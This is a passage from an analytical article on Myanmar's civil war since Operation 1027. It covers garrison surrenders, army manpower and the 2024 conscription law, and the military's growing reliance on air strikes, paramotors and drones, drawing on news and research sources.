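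The alliance also used small drones to drop bombs on army positions. Min Aung Hlaing put the number of bombs at 25,000 and admitted that they had forced his troops to retreat, according to Oman Observer's *High-impact 'drop bombs' retake the sky from Myanmar junta*. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* puts it at about 20,000. The MNDAA and TNLA still sent fighters into massed frontal assaults, and Michaels thought it likely that the alliance had suffered more than 1,000 casualties by December.

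The alliance captured more than 100 positions in two weeks and claimed 161 by 20 November. It took many of them without a fight because the regime, facing perhaps 10,000 attackers, ordered its troops out of dozens of small posts and regrouped them at larger bases. By late November the alliance had overrun only four battalion headquarters, so most of the regime's force in northern Shan State was still intact.

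### The surrender at Laukkai

The MNDAA then besieged Laukkai, while China closed the border and blocked supplies to the town. After about a week of intense fighting, the army's Regional Operations Command there surrendered on 4 January 2024. Narinjara News (2024) reports that 228 officers, including six brigadier generals, and 1,895 other soldiers laid down their arms in the town, and 266 more at a hill base. That makes 2,389, not counting relatives, whom the Bangkok Post numbered at about 1,600. Abuza called it the largest surrender in the history of Myanmar's military.

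In practice it was a negotiated evacuation. The troops disabled or destroyed some of their larger weapons, handed over their small arms and travelled in MNDAA vehicles to Lashio, where they had asked to go. According to Abuza, the alliance let them leave because storming the town would have brought too many losses and because it did not have the resources to look after so many prisoners. But the decision also returned some 2,400 men to an army that was short of soldiers.

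It is still unclear whether the generals had permission to withdraw. Abuza mentions reports that Min Aung Hlaing himself approved the withdrawal. *Problems extend beyond battlefield for Myanmar's battered regime* (Michaels, 2024) suggests that the commanders may have left too early. They gave up the town, the regime's best bargaining chip, days before the next round of Chinese-brokered talks.

The regime arrested all six generals. In late January, The Irrawaddy's sources said that three had been sentenced to death and three to life imprisonment for "shamefully abandoning" their posts. The regime's spokesman replied that there was no sentence yet, according to Radio Free Asia's *Fate of junta officers unclear following surrender to rebels*. In February, two military sources confirmed the sentences to AFP (Dawn, *3 Myanmar army officers sentenced to death*, 2024). In The Irrawaddy's *Executing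 Myanmar Junta Generals Will Backfire*, former army captain Win Naing Soe said he thought the punishment would weaken the military because soldiers who expected it on their return would flee or consider joining the resistance.

A ceasefire on 11 January left the alliance holding what it had taken. According to the Rakhine news outlet DMG, the captured equipment included eight tanks, 16 armoured vehicles, two multiple-rocket launchers and 20 mortars and howitzers.

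### Offensives in the rest of the country

Other groups attacked once they saw how badly the army was doing in northern Shan State. Their results varied widely.

The AA was the most successful. It opened its own offensive in Rakhine State on 13 November 2023. In mid-January, after heavy casualties, it took the town of Paletwa in neighbouring Chin State. It then moved down the Kaladan River, besieging one battalion base after another. In the town of Minbya, one battalion fell on 28 January and the last two surrendered on 6 February, according to Radio Free Asia's *Arakan Army captures two junta battalions in Rakhine state*. Two days later the AA took Mrauk-U, the capital of the old Arakanese kingdom.

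International Crisis Group's *Breaking Away* (2024) reports that by August the AA had taken thousands of prisoners and at least 850 of the regime's personnel had fled to Bangladesh. According to the report, the army had been in a weak position for years because the AA already controlled the countryside around the towns. The AA's advance also brought serious abuses. According to many reports, the AA was responsible for an attack on 5 August that killed perhaps as many as 200 Rohingya civilians as they tried to flee the town of Maungdaw. The AA denies responsibility.

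In Kayah State, a coalition of Karenni groups launched Operation 1111 on 11 November and captured about half of Loikaw, the state capital. The attack stalled, and the army retook the city after about six months. But the regime had to pull troops from other positions to defend Loikaw, which let the Karenni groups consolidate their hold on remote areas and several small towns.

The KIA made a few attacks in late 2023 and began its main Kachin offensive on 7 March 2024. IISS (2024) thought the KIA was trying to clear a network of hilltop artillery bases overlooking its headquarters at Laiza. The KIA's spokesman claimed that it had captured about 70 bases and camps in two months, according to BNI's *KIA Captured Over 70 Junta Military Installations*.

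In Chin State, the AA helped a local alliance called the Chin Brotherhood capture Matupi on 29 June 2024. During that operation the AA clashed directly with the Chin National Front for the first time, although both were fighting the regime.

### Lashio and Ann

The ceasefire in northern Shan State lasted until 24 June 2024, when the TNLA attacked towns on the highway between Mandalay and Lashio. PDF units under TNLA command moved towards Mandalay. On 3 July the MNDAA besieged Lashio, the largest town in northern Shan State and the seat of the Northeastern Command. China opposed the renewed offensive and cut off power to Laukkai. The MNDAA declared two ceasefires to placate Beijing, but kept fighting through both.

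USIP estimates that about 5,000 soldiers defended Lashio against 6,000 attackers from the MNDAA, PDFs and other local forces. The TNLA had blocked attempts to resupply the garrison by taking towns along the highway, according to Asia Sentinel's *Myanmar’s Collapsing North*. The headquarters fell on 3 August. The MNDAA captured two brigadier generals and Major General Soe Tint, the highest-ranking officer resistance forces had captured since the coup, Radio Free Asia reported in *Top Myanmar army officers seized by insurgents in Shan state, junta says* (2024).

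USIP estimates that the month of fighting killed around 2,000 soldiers and 500 resistance fighters. Another 4,783 people surrendered, including 2,000 soldiers. Abuza gave DW a lower figure of over 1,000 men who surrendered. The USIP paper openly favours the resistance, and its count of army dead may be too high. But even if half as many died, that would be one defender in five, and soldiers who had simply lost the will to fight would not have taken such losses.

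The Western Command, at Ann in Rakhine State, fell in a similar way. The AA captured the town on 6 December 2024 and surrounded the headquarters. In a video, it told the men inside that if they surrendered early they could see their families early, as May Gyi Shin (2024) reported in *Besieged Western Command on brink of falling into AA hands*. The AA took the headquarters on 20 December and captured its deputy commander and chief of staff, both brigadier generals. By then the AA controlled 13 of Rakhine's 17 townships, according to the Associated Press report *An ethnic armed group in western Myanmar claims to have captured*.

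### Why garrisons gave up

Garrisons that surrendered could usually no longer get help. The regime had left many battalions guarding exposed hilltops, and it had refused an early Chinese suggestion to let the MNDAA and TNLA run their own areas. When the attackers cut the roads, the men had only the food, ammunition and medicine in the base. A source close to the MNDAA told Mizzima (2024) that shortages and injuries led to the surrender at Laukkai.

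Some of these battalions were very small. The MNDAA said that Light Infantry Battalion 143 had 41 members when it surrendered on 30 October 2023. It said that Light Infantry Battalion 129 surrendered on 12 November with more than 120 soldiers and 134 relatives, whom its commander also had to protect. Both accounts are the MNDAA's claims, and Michaels, writing in November 2023, had found no confirmed surrender of an entire battalion in northern Shan State.

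The army had few reinforcements to send. In March 2023 it had begun moving units out of Shan State, trusting China to keep the peace there, and almost a month into Operation 1027 only small groups of reinforcements had arrived. In Rakhine, the Arakan Army besieged bases, confident that no relief would come. The largest relief attempt was in the south-east, where Karen forces had defeated the garrison of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, in April 2024. According to USIP, a column of 3,000 troops had to retreat without getting close to the town. The military regained Myawaddy with the help of a rival Karen faction, according to International Crisis Group.

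Surrender terms were often generous. The MNDAA gave each soldier of Battalion 129 one million kyat (about $476) and said it had driven everyone safely to where they wanted to go, according to Soe San Aung in *Another junta battalion surrenders to rebels in Myanmar’s Shan state*. Unlike defectors, the battalion's soldiers only had to hand over their weapons, and their families left with them.

The death sentences after Laukkai made such a deal riskier for commanders who planned to return to the army. The generals at Lashio fought for a month and were captured. The sentences may have influenced them, but Lashio was also far more important to the regime and much better defended than Laukkai.

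Garrisons that were less isolated, or faced weaker attackers, often held. In November 2023 a small force of police and soldiers at Tigyaing, in Sagaing Region, drove off fighters from the KIA, the AA and the PDFs. According to DMG's *Captured junta military officer advises colleagues to surrender*, after Ann fell, its captured chief of staff appeared in an AA video urging the garrisons at Sittwe, Kyaukphyu and Manaung to surrender because reinforcements would struggle to reach them. The army still held Sittwe, the coastal state capital, in August 2025. The navy can presumably supply it by sea.

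The army had the same morale problems when it lost Lashio as when it recovered Loikaw. The MNDAA and TNLA had better access to weapons and ammunition from China than any other group fighting the regime, and Michaels considers this and their long preparation the two main reasons for their success. The attackers' strength and the garrison's isolation therefore explain where the army lost better than differences in its soldiers' loyalty do.

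### Defeat in place of defection

The army lost soldiers much faster through defeat than it had through defection. At least 6,000 soldiers surrendered in the six months after Operation 1027 began, more than all the defectors USIP had counted by October 2024. But that total appears to include the Laukkai garrison. If it does, about 40 percent of the men who surrendered were from that garrison and went straight back to the army.

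If the six brigadiers gave up Laukkai without permission, their surrender might come close to what Stephan and Chenoweth count as defection, because some 2,400 men would have followed them against the wishes of the high command. But the brigadiers then led their men back to the army, which soon put the six on trial. They had refused to fight a hopeless battle, and there is no sign that they wanted to bring down the regime.

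The attackers also lost fighters when they took bases by force. The TNLA had at most 8,000 fighters, and at least 49 of them died capturing the town of Namhsan alone. A battalion that changed sides would have added soldiers instead. The captured tanks and howitzers made up for part of the losses.

The defeats damaged the leadership. Serving and retired officers openly criticized Min Aung Hlaing, and after Lashio fell, Michaels told the Associated Press that it seemed "increasingly unlikely" that the army could survive with him in charge (Associated Press' *Strategically important military HQ appears to have fallen to Myanmar resistance*). Min Aung Hlaing kept his command for almost 20 more months. No major unit mutinied, and few officers openly turned on him, as USIP noted.

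The resistance did not take any of the big cities of central Myanmar either. In September 2024 a PDF unit came within 10 kilometres of Mandalay, the second-largest city, and the regime sent a sizeable force against it. Michaels (2024), in *Is the Brotherhood headed to Mandalay?*, judged that the PDFs could not take the city soon without substantial help from the TNLA and MNDAA. Those groups had lost many fighters and faced Chinese restrictions on ammunition and fuel. They would first have had to deal with a large garrison at Pyin Oo Lwin, then fight on the open plain. The MNDAA said publicly that it had no plans to attack Mandalay. Nobody tried to take the city, so it is unknown whether the army would have held it.

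The pause gave the army time to recover. After Lashio fell, USIP saw no sign of the army regrouping and thought it lacked the capacity to change the war's course. A month earlier, in *China pressures Myanmar opposition groups to halt latest offensive* (2024), Michaels had pointed to the first conscripts, new drones and steady munitions production, and thought the regime might start to reverse some of its losses in 2025, which it did. MoeMaKa's *Myanmar’s Political and Military Situation and Strategy* (2026) describes the second half of 2024 as the peak of the resistance's military success. It lists the towns the army has since retaken in northern Shan State and north of Mandalay, but notes that the army had regained no territory in Rakhine over the previous year.

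## Troop shortages and the 2024 conscription law

By August 2024 the military had lost so many men that it could no longer send its mobile divisions on counter-offensives, according to Michaels. In February, the regime had activated a law allowing it to draft civilians. Opponents expected the conscripts to desert or turn on their officers. Thousands seem to have deserted, but most have stayed, and in some front-line columns conscripts now outnumber regular soldiers.

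### How large the army was

Before the coup, most published estimates put the armed forces at between 300,000 and 400,000 people. According to Selth, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2022, the armed forces never had more than 186,000 members until the 1988 uprising, after which the generals began a huge expansion. By the early 2000s, observers widely accepted a total of 400,000. A few claimed 500,000 or more because they had mistaken the planned size for the actual one. By 2021 the usual estimate was 300,000 to 350,000, but Selth stressed that nobody knew the real number.

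During its expansion, the army had added battalions much faster than it recruited men to fill them. According to Ye Myo Hein's 2023 analysis for USIP, it had 168 infantry battalions in 1988 and 504 in 2007. A battalion's official strength rose to 857 in 2001, but its average actual strength fell from more than 670 in 1988 to about 250 in 2008. Multiplying the number of battalions by their official strength therefore greatly overstates the number of infantry. For the 522 battalions of 2023, it gives about 447,000, more than the common estimates for the army, navy and air force combined.

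Ye Myo Hein estimated the military's size from battalion strengths in internal military documents, which defectors and battlefield reports corroborated. One document showed 16,687 soldiers in the 100 battalions of the ten light infantry divisions, the army's strongest combat troops. None of these battalions had more than 200 soldiers. He put the other 422 battalions at 52,000 to 55,000 soldiers. That makes about 70,000 combat troops, or some 134 per battalion, less than a sixth of a battalion's official strength. Including the navy, the air force and the support corps, he estimated a total of about 150,000. He documented the combat battalions much more fully than the other 80,000 people.

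Some of those 134 had to stay behind to guard the base. A leaked order required commanders to deploy at least 85 combat troops and threatened punishment for those who sent fewer. Of 21 battalions at the front in Karen State, 14 fell short.

Later evidence supports the low battalion figures. ISP-Myanmar's *Pandemonium* (2024) cites a leaked list from July 2023 showing one light infantry battalion with 132 troops. A battalion that surrendered at Konkyan during Operation 1027 had 93, though it may already have lost men in the fighting. ISP-Myanmar estimates that the whole military had just over 200,000 personnel at its peak, about 160,000 before the coup and fewer than 100,000 by February 2024. This is even lower than Ye Myo Hein's estimate of no more than 130,000 for late 2023.

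False rosters may have hidden the shortage from the generals. A former adjutant told Ye Myo Hein that his main job had been to falsify his battalion's figures on deserters. His commander feared being charged or losing a promotion if he reported them all, and used the missing men's pay to attract recruits. The adjutant lost track of how many soldiers there were. Because false rosters count soldiers who are not there, estimates based on internal documents could still be too high. In USIP's *Myanmar's Fateful Conscription Law* (2024), Ye Myo Hein argues that the inflated reports made the generals complacent, and that they also expected air strikes and heavy weapons to make up for any shortage of troops.

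Voluntary recruitment had never filled the gap. The army wanted each battalion to find ten recruits a month, or about 96,000 a year in total. According to ISP-Myanmar, it recruited about 12,000 a year between 2000 and 2020, many of them by force or through recruiters who bought and sold men, and lost 4,800 a year to desertion. After the coup the army raised its average signing bonus from 500,000 to 2.5 million kyat and accepted criminals, drug addicts and people with heavy debts, but it was still losing men faster than it could replace them.

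### The law and how the regime enforces it

An earlier junta passed the People's Military Service Law in November 2010, just before it held elections, but no government used it for 13 years. Ye Myo Hein thinks the generals held back because they feared that conscripts would disrupt operations or turn their weapons on the regime. On 10 February 2024, after three months of defeats, the regime put the law into force.

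The conscription law applies to men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27, who must serve for two years. Doctors, engineers and other specialists can be called up until 45 if they are men and 35 if they are women, and must serve for three years. During a state of emergency the term can rise to five years. The law exempts married women, people with lifelong disabilities and Buddhist, Christian and Hindu clergy, but it does not mention Muslim clergy. Students and sole carers of elderly parents can defer, but must serve the full term later even if they have passed the age limit. The regime counted 14 million eligible people, 6.3 million of them men, and planned to take 5,000 a month. Evasion carries up to five years in prison, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s forced conscription* (2025).

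A lottery or rotation officially decides who is conscripted, but MoeMaKa's *Civil War and Forced Recruitment* (2026) reports that recruiters first take people with little money or few connections. Local officials have quotas to fill. In September 2026, ward administrators in Myingyan, a town in Mandalay Region, went round with megaphones demanding at least one recruit from each ward, and residents said officials were extorting monthly conscription fees from households (Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Uses Loudspeakers to Demand Conscripts from Mandalay’s Myingyan Wards* (2026)). ISP-Myanmar had predicted that the law would spread bribery at every level, noting that in other countries corruption often arises over medical exemptions and the use of substitutes.

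Michaels reports that the USDP gathered thousands of recruits by offering cash, and that some desperately poor young men, especially from slums, enlisted for the steady salary. By April 2026 he credited the party with tens of thousands of conscripts, but he did not say how many it had paid.

Soldiers and police seize people when lists and money do not produce enough recruits. The Karen Human Rights Group (KHRG) interviewed two conscripts who escaped in April 2026. One, whom it calls Maung Q, had fallen asleep drunk on a Yangon street in April 2024 when two recruiters put him on a bus. At the recruitment centre, soldiers asked each man whether he would join and beat those who refused until they agreed. At the centre, Maung Q also saw prisoners, men with mental disabilities, and men over 40. Once the centre had 200 people, trucks took them to a training school. The other conscript, a mason,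 was at home in September 2025 when soldiers entered, hit him in the face with a rifle butt and drove him away.

The regime has also recruited minors. In August 2026, soldiers and immigration officials in Kale, Sagaing Region, checked household registrations to find men of conscription age and made underage students sign pledges to enlist later, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Intensifies Conscription Drive in Kale* (2026). Three months later, some recruits were underage, Khin Yi Yi Zaw reported for Myanmar Now in *An army of unwilling soldiers* (2026).

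### How many people the army has taken

The regime does not publish totals, so outsiders mostly count the batches of recruits and estimate the size of each. The first batch had 5,155 men. The Myanmar Defense and Security Institute (MDSI), a research group that defectors founded, estimates that the army has taken about 4,700 conscripts a month on average, according to DMG's *Junta conscripted over 60,000 recruits in 2025, report says* (2026). A typical batch of about 4,800 is therefore a reasonable assumption, and it gives a rough check on the published totals:

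| Date of estimate | Batches called | Published total | Total at 4,800 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 16 | 60,000–80,000 | 76,800 |
| February 2026 | about 20 | more than 90,000 | 96,000 |
| April 2026 | 23 | nearly 100,000 | 110,400 |
| September 2026 | 27 | more than 135,000 | 129,600 |

The August 2025 estimate is from Michaels. Burma News International's *Young conscripts reportedly among junta columns operating in Katha Township* (2026) attributes the February figure to military analysts. The April total comes from MDSI, as reported in DVB's *Only 12 percent of conscripts return home after two-year military service ends* (2026). It looks low for 23 batches but fits the 21 that had finished training by then. DVB reported the September total, which comes from the NUG. It equals 27 batches of exactly 5,000, so the NUG may have multiplied the number of batches by their official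 size rather than counted recruits.

Figures from Mon State offer a partial check on the size of national batches. Burma News International's *Over 5,400 conscripted in Mon State* cites data from the Than Lwin Times, a local outlet, on the first 26 batches, which averaged about 208 people each from the state. Mon State has roughly 4 percent of Myanmar's population, which would suggest national batches of about 5,000. However, at least some of the local figures are estimates, since the outlet worked out the size of the latest group from photographs.

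MDSI counted more than 60,000 recruits in 2025. About 400 a month were ordinary recruits, so conscripts alone came to about 56,000. That year's intake was still about six times the annual figure before the coup. The 30th batch was in training in November 2026, which would bring the total for all batches to about 144,000.

Most of these people enlarged the army rather than replacing men it had lost. The NUG's claims for July 2024 to August 2026 add up to about 54,000 soldiers who were killed or wounded, defected or deserted. Even if those claims are right, the army took in about 80,000 more conscripts than the number of soldiers it lost in these ways, though losses to capture, illness and retirement would reduce the gain.

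A leaked roster shows that Infantry Battalion 421 sent 152 people to the front in July 2026, more than an average battalion had in total in 2023. Of these, 109 were conscripts, 22 regular soldiers and 11 officers, according to Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* (2026), which does not account for the other ten. Captain Zin Yaw, the defector who obtained the roster, said conscripts fill the flanks and the most dangerous positions. One battalion may not be typical, but the NUG also says conscripts make up as much as 80 percent of some columns.

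The army has also kept most of the conscripts whose two years are up. By DVB's count, it had released 631 (12 percent) of the 5,155 men in the first batch by the time their term ended in April 2026. Some of the others may have died or deserted, and Zin Yaw suggested that the army might keep some as full-time soldiers. A man in Yangon who helps people avoid conscription guessed that half of all conscripts had died, according to DVB's *First batch of military conscripts in Myanmar complete mandated two-years of service* (2026). That would be close to 50,000 deaths, more than twice the number the NUG claims for all soldiers in the 26 months to August. Retention is probably the main reason so few have come home. In November, DVB reported that only two of more than 50 young people conscripted in the town of Myanaung had been allowed to return.

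### Whether conscripts fight

When the regime activated the law, Ye Myo Hein predicted that conscripts would become subversives, defectors and untrustworthy subordinates, and hasten the army's end. Gun Maw of the KIA said the law marked "the end of the end" for the regime.

Michaels found nearly the opposite in August 2025, reporting that conscripts appeared to fight effectively and had not deserted or defected en masse. He noted that many had received several months of extra training instead of going straight to the front. Regime sources told him that Russian advisers had helped write the new basic course. By then the army also had enough men to rest some of its existing units.

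Most evidence since then supports him, and some of it comes from the army's enemies. Sommerville's June 2026 BBC report, *Inside Myanmar, rebels are losing ground as military forces men into army*, includes interviews with two PDF commanders. Ko Kaung, a battalion commander, said that conscription had become his main problem on the battlefield because it gave the military "limitless manpower". Da Wa said that the conscripts were unwilling but were getting better at following orders. Commanders who are losing ground have a motive to blame the enemy's numbers, but not to praise the discipline of men they expected to desert. MDSI's defectors and RSIS, a Singapore research institute, also credit conscription with making the army's counter-offensives possible.

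There are also many reports of escapes. In 2024 a man named Aung Aung and ten others fled a training centre in Magway Region in heavy rain, wearing little more than their underwear. On 25 November 2026 ten men escaped from a working high school in Ye-U, Sagaing Region, where soldiers and militiamen were holding 22 people. Deserters who reached the Arakan Army said many soldiers were leaving the Natyaekan base, according to Burma News International's *Junta Shoots Conscripts Who Try to Flee*. Sommerville met four conscripts who had slipped away one night on their way to wash and then walked into a PDF patrol.

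In nearly all these cases people escaped alone or in small groups, often before they reached the front. Natyaekan may be an exception, but the claim comes from men under the Arakan Army's protection. CFR wrote of "massive defections" among low-ranking soldiers in 2025, but it quoted a figure of just over 2,000 people in nine months, including prisoners and men who surrendered.

The NUG's figure of 20,000 deserters, most of them conscripts, is the best evidence against Michaels. It amounts to about 770 desertions a month, nearly twice the average for 2000 to 2020. But the army was also taking in far more people. In the earlier period it lost 40 men to desertion for every 100 it recruited, by ISP-Myanmar's estimates, whereas the NUG's figures imply about 15 for every 100 conscripts. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, the army has retained its conscripts better than it used to retain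 its recruits.

Fear explains some of this. When one trainee ran away from Maung Q's school, the army caught him and made 200 others beat him until they could not recognize his face. Nay Lin, a conscript who defected to the Arakan Army in 2025, said he saw his commander's aide kill two soldiers, and that the commander had ordered men at the perimeter to shoot anyone who retreated. Other defectors made similar accusations in DMG's *Defectors accuse regime of killing conscripts for fleeing battlefields* (2025). Conscripts, like regular soldiers, have families whom the army can punish.

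Conscripts who surrender may still be returned to the army. Maung Q was at a base on the Thai border in May 2025 when Karen forces and PDFs captured it. He and 45 others, including the operations commander, surrendered. The Karen forces did not want to hold prisoners, so they took the men across the river to the Thai authorities, who sent them back to Myanmar after talks with the military. Three months later he was back with his old battalion.

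How well conscripts fight probably depends on who leads them and whether they get food. The mason told KHRG that when shooting started he lay down and never fired his gun. He escaped after Karen fighters killed or wounded almost everyone in his column. Maung Q ran off to look for water after days without food, while soldiers in his unit were dying of hunger. Men who escape probably served in the worst units, so these accounts do not refute Michaels's general judgement, but they suggest that some conscripts add little to an attack. Even an unwilling man can still guard a road or base, which frees a better soldier to fight elsewhere.

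### Flight abroad and conscription by the other side

The law's first effect was an exodus. Within days of its activation, so many people wanted to go to Thailand that the Thai embassy in Yangon limited visa applicants to 400 a day. Others crossed the border illegally. Young people were still leaving in September 2026, according to DVB. Families of those who stay may not learn what happened to them. DVB reported in November that some conscripts had died at the front and their bodies had not been returned home.

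The regime can draw on fewer men than its national count of eligible men implies, because it can only seize people where it has officials or troops. Although 144,000 conscripts are only about 2 percent of that count, the regime's use of night raids and underage recruits suggests that men are getting harder to find. There is no sign yet that batches of conscripts are getting smaller.

ISP-Myanmar and Ye Myo Hein expected the law to drive young people into the resistance. Some did join, but Khin Yi Yi Zaw reported that by November 2026 resistance groups were attracting fewer volunteers. Ko Kaung said his side could not recruit as easily as the military and could not afford the equipment it needed.

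Several ethnic armies also conscript people, and some did so long before the regime. In northern Shan State they have traditionally demanded one person from each household. ISP-Myanmar found that they call up people from the age of 15 or 16 and may detain a father or another relative until an evader reports for service. The TNLA takes only Ta'ang people, while the MNDAA takes anyone in its territory and, according to Michaels, has conscripted children. The Arakan Army introduced compulsory service in March 2025 and has abducted some of its recruits. Two months later it banned men and women from leaving Rakhine State, which Michaels took as a sign that it was also running short of people.

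## Air strikes, artillery and drones in place of ground troops

The military was using aircraft and artillery to make up for its lack of infantry long before the first conscripts reached the front. From 2024 it added thousands of drones. This firepower has kept besieged garrisons alive and made towns captured by resistance forces dangerous to live in, but the army has still needed soldiers to retake ground.

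### Jets, artillery and powered paragliders

The air force has about 100 warplanes, including Chinese-designed JF-17s and Russian MiG-29s and Sukhoi-30s, according to Reuters' *Iranian jet fuel shipments to Myanmar circumvent sanctions on both countries*. It also flies Russian attack helicopters and has converted some transport planes into bombers. Many of its opponents have no weapons that can hit a jet. Since the change of command in March 2026, groups of two to five jets have regularly made sustained attacks on a single target, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026).

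Lower-level commanders in the field used to need senior approval for air support. By late 2025 they could request it directly, which made it easier to bomb a position just before infantry attacked it, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’*.

The army uses artillery for similar purposes at shorter range. According to IISS, its most common collective punishment in the borderlands was to shell villages where ethnic armies operated. ACLED's *Four years after the 2021 coup in Myanmar* found that by 2024 shelling and air strikes had both overtaken the military's older ways of attacking civilians, such as shooting and torture by ground troops.

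The military has also bought two kinds of light aircraft that cost less than helicopters and take less training to fly. A paramotor is a paraglider with an engine. It carries up to three soldiers, who can shoot or drop bombs, and UN News (2025) reports that it can carry 120mm mortar rounds. ACLED recorded two paramotor attacks in 2024, 353 in 2025 and more than 100 in the first five months of 2026, according to The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction on Myanmar’s villages* (2026). Gyrocopters, small two-seat aircraft with a rotor, fly faster, higher and further than paramotors. ACLED counted 69 gyrocopter attacks in 2025 and another 74 by June 2026.

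Rifle fire can bring down paramotors, so the military mostly uses them where resistance groups are short of guns and ammunition. Gyrocopters sometimes fly with heavier aircraft. On 7 September 2026, two gyrocopters and an Mi-35 helicopter attacked a vehicle repair workshop near a village market in Ye-U, Sagaing Region, killing seven people, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta’s Airstrike Kills Seven Civilians in Sagaing’s Ye-U*.

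By late 2025 ACLED had counted 19 drone models available to the military. They range from the DJI Mavic, a consumer camera drone that can lift about 100 grams, to the CH-4, which can carry 345 kilograms and fly for 40 hours.

### How many strikes, and how many dead

The most complete yearly figures come from Nyan Lynn Thit Analytica's *Aerial Attacks Carried Out by the Military Junta (January-March 2026)* (2026), which draws on 43 news outlets and statements from resistance organizations. It counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single incident.

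| Period | Air strike incidents | Civilians killed | Killed per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–December 2021 | 85 | 63 | 74 |
| 2022 | 339 | 260 | 77 |
| 2023 | 1,221 | 577 | 47 |
| 2024 | 2,504 | 1,336 | 53 |
| 2025 | 2,436 | 1,733 | 71 |
| January–March 2026 | 467 | 459 | 98 |

The table leaves out drones, paramotors and gyrocopters, which the group counts separately. Another 245 attacks on civilians with these aircraft killed 126 people in the first quarter of 2026. The rise in deaths per incident agrees with ACLED's finding that the military's strikes in 2026 were fewer but deadlier.

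ACLED found that air and drone strikes rose by about 30 percent in 2025, while the table, which uses a different dataset, shows a slight fall. ACLED's category includes drones, whose use was growing quickly, and this may explain much of the difference. ACLED also records strikes during active fighting as part of the battle, so its air strike figures miss much of the air support for troops.

DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026) uses ACLED's data to compare air strikes with ground clashes. Both rose until 2023. From 2024 clashes levelled off, but air strikes kept rising and reached their highest level in 2025. After the earthquake of March 2025, several armed groups declared ceasefires and clashes fell for a time, but the monthly number of air strikes peaked. This suggests that the military was not using aircraft only to support its troops in ground clashes.

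Estimates of the dead vary more than counts of strikes. The NUG had recorded 6,467 civilian deaths from air strikes by late October 2026, according to Reuters' *Myanmar military airstrike on village school killed at least 30 people* (2026). AAPP counts only victims whose names it knows. It had confirmed 1,505 by June 2025 and was still checking another 1,349, according to its report *The People’s Plight Under Airstrikes*. The Myanmar Internet Project counted 728 people killed in the first quarter of 2026, according to Burma News International's *94% of Airstrike Deaths Occur in Internet Shutdown Areas* (2026). That is 269 more than in the table, perhaps because the project's figure is not limited to civilians.

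In one of the deadliest strikes of 2026, the military bombed an Arakan Army detention centre in Ann township on 8 March. The strike killed 116 prisoners of war by the Arakan Army's count, according to Burma News International's *Junta continues airstrikes despite shrinking jet fuel supplies*. By July, ACLED had recorded at least six strikes on resistance detention centres, with 153 deaths in all. It is not clear that the military meant to kill its own captured soldiers, but soldiers who hear of such strikes have less reason to think surrender will keep them safe.

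On 22 January an air strike killed more than 50 civilians in Kawngjar, a village across the river from Bhamo in Kachin State, according to Burma News International's *Junta launches series of airstrikes on KIO-controlled areas*. The September strike on the market in Kyauktaw killed 50. Witnesses said 12 people died in November when the military bombed a camp for displaced people in Rakhine State (AFP's *Myanmar airstrike on displaced persons camp kills 12* (2026)).

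On 26 November the military attacked a school and monastery compound in Sinbaungwe township, Magway Region, during a religious ceremony. According to the NUG and a local resistance authority, it used four 500-pound bombs, 12 artillery shells and seven suicide drones. At least 30 people died, including an infant and several schoolchildren. The NUG's spokesman said nine of the dead were resistance fighters.

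### The drone contest

The resistance took up armed drones before the military did, because it had no other aircraft. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported resistance drone strike to December 2021, in Pale township, Sagaing. Fighters bought Chinese agricultural drones and smaller camera drones online, smuggled them over the border and adapted them to carry explosives, sometimes with 3D-printed parts. According to Arnold's *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026), drones let new groups with few rifles attack checkpoints and bases otherwise beyond their reach. Videos of the attacks also helped them raise money.

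With Operation 1027, the resistance went from scattered drone attacks to mass bombing. In April 2024 its drones reached the military's headquarters and an air base in Naypyidaw. That November, 24 drones attacked an air base and an infantry division's base at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, and damaged two aircraft. The raid took nearly a year to plan, and its organizers lost a dozen drones in trials and in the attack. Arnold judges that such raids were never frequent enough to ground the military's jets.

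The military had little interest in cheap drones at first. It already controlled the air, and it used a few Chinese military models mainly for surveillance. After its defeats in late 2023, it copied its opponents. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and refitted them for combat, and in July it created a Directorate of Drone Warfare under an army general. Some of its suicide drones had the same design as ones the resistance had long made, although ACLED notes that both sides may have taken their plans from the same outside sources.

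Foreign help sped up the copying. China has supplied drones and training, and Chinese specialists have helped Myanmar's arms factories make drones and bombs. In 2024 Russia provided Orlan-10E and Orion-2 surveillance drones and jamming equipment. A Russian company, Albatross, has discussed setting up drone schools and factories in Myanmar. Arnold thinks it likely that Russian advisers also pass on tactics from Ukraine, but says the extent is unclear.

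Jammers did much to end the resistance's lead in drones. A jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so that the drone crashes, flies home or hovers until its battery runs out. By 2025 almost all the military's major bases had jammers that blocked four frequency channels at up to 1,000 metres, according to a soldier in the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) interviewed by ACLED. Most resistance drones could use only three channels. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground.

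New drones were also getting harder to buy. In November 2024 China began restricting exports of drones and parts after a request from the regime. An agricultural drone that had cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025.

By January 2026 the military had the initiative in drone warfare, according to Arnold. It has since used drones against civilians more often. Nyan Lynn Thit Analytica's *Aerial Attacks Carried Out by the Military Junta (September-December 2025)* (2026) recorded 105 such attacks in four months, and the group's next report recorded 145 in three. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributed the largest share of drone strikes in February 2026 to the military.

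The resistance may be able to recover. Arnold expects it to turn to drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. These were already common in Ukraine in late 2024, but resistance groups in Myanmar had not adopted them by the end of 2025.

### The people who still have to obey

An infantry assault fails if the soldiers lie down, run away or surrender. An air strike on the same position needs only a few pilots and a ground crew at a distant base, and the military can select and watch this small group much more closely than a whole battalion. In 2023 and 2024, far more soldiers left the war by surrendering in besieged bases than by defecting. Air crews rarely have the chance to surrender because the resistance cannot easily surround them.

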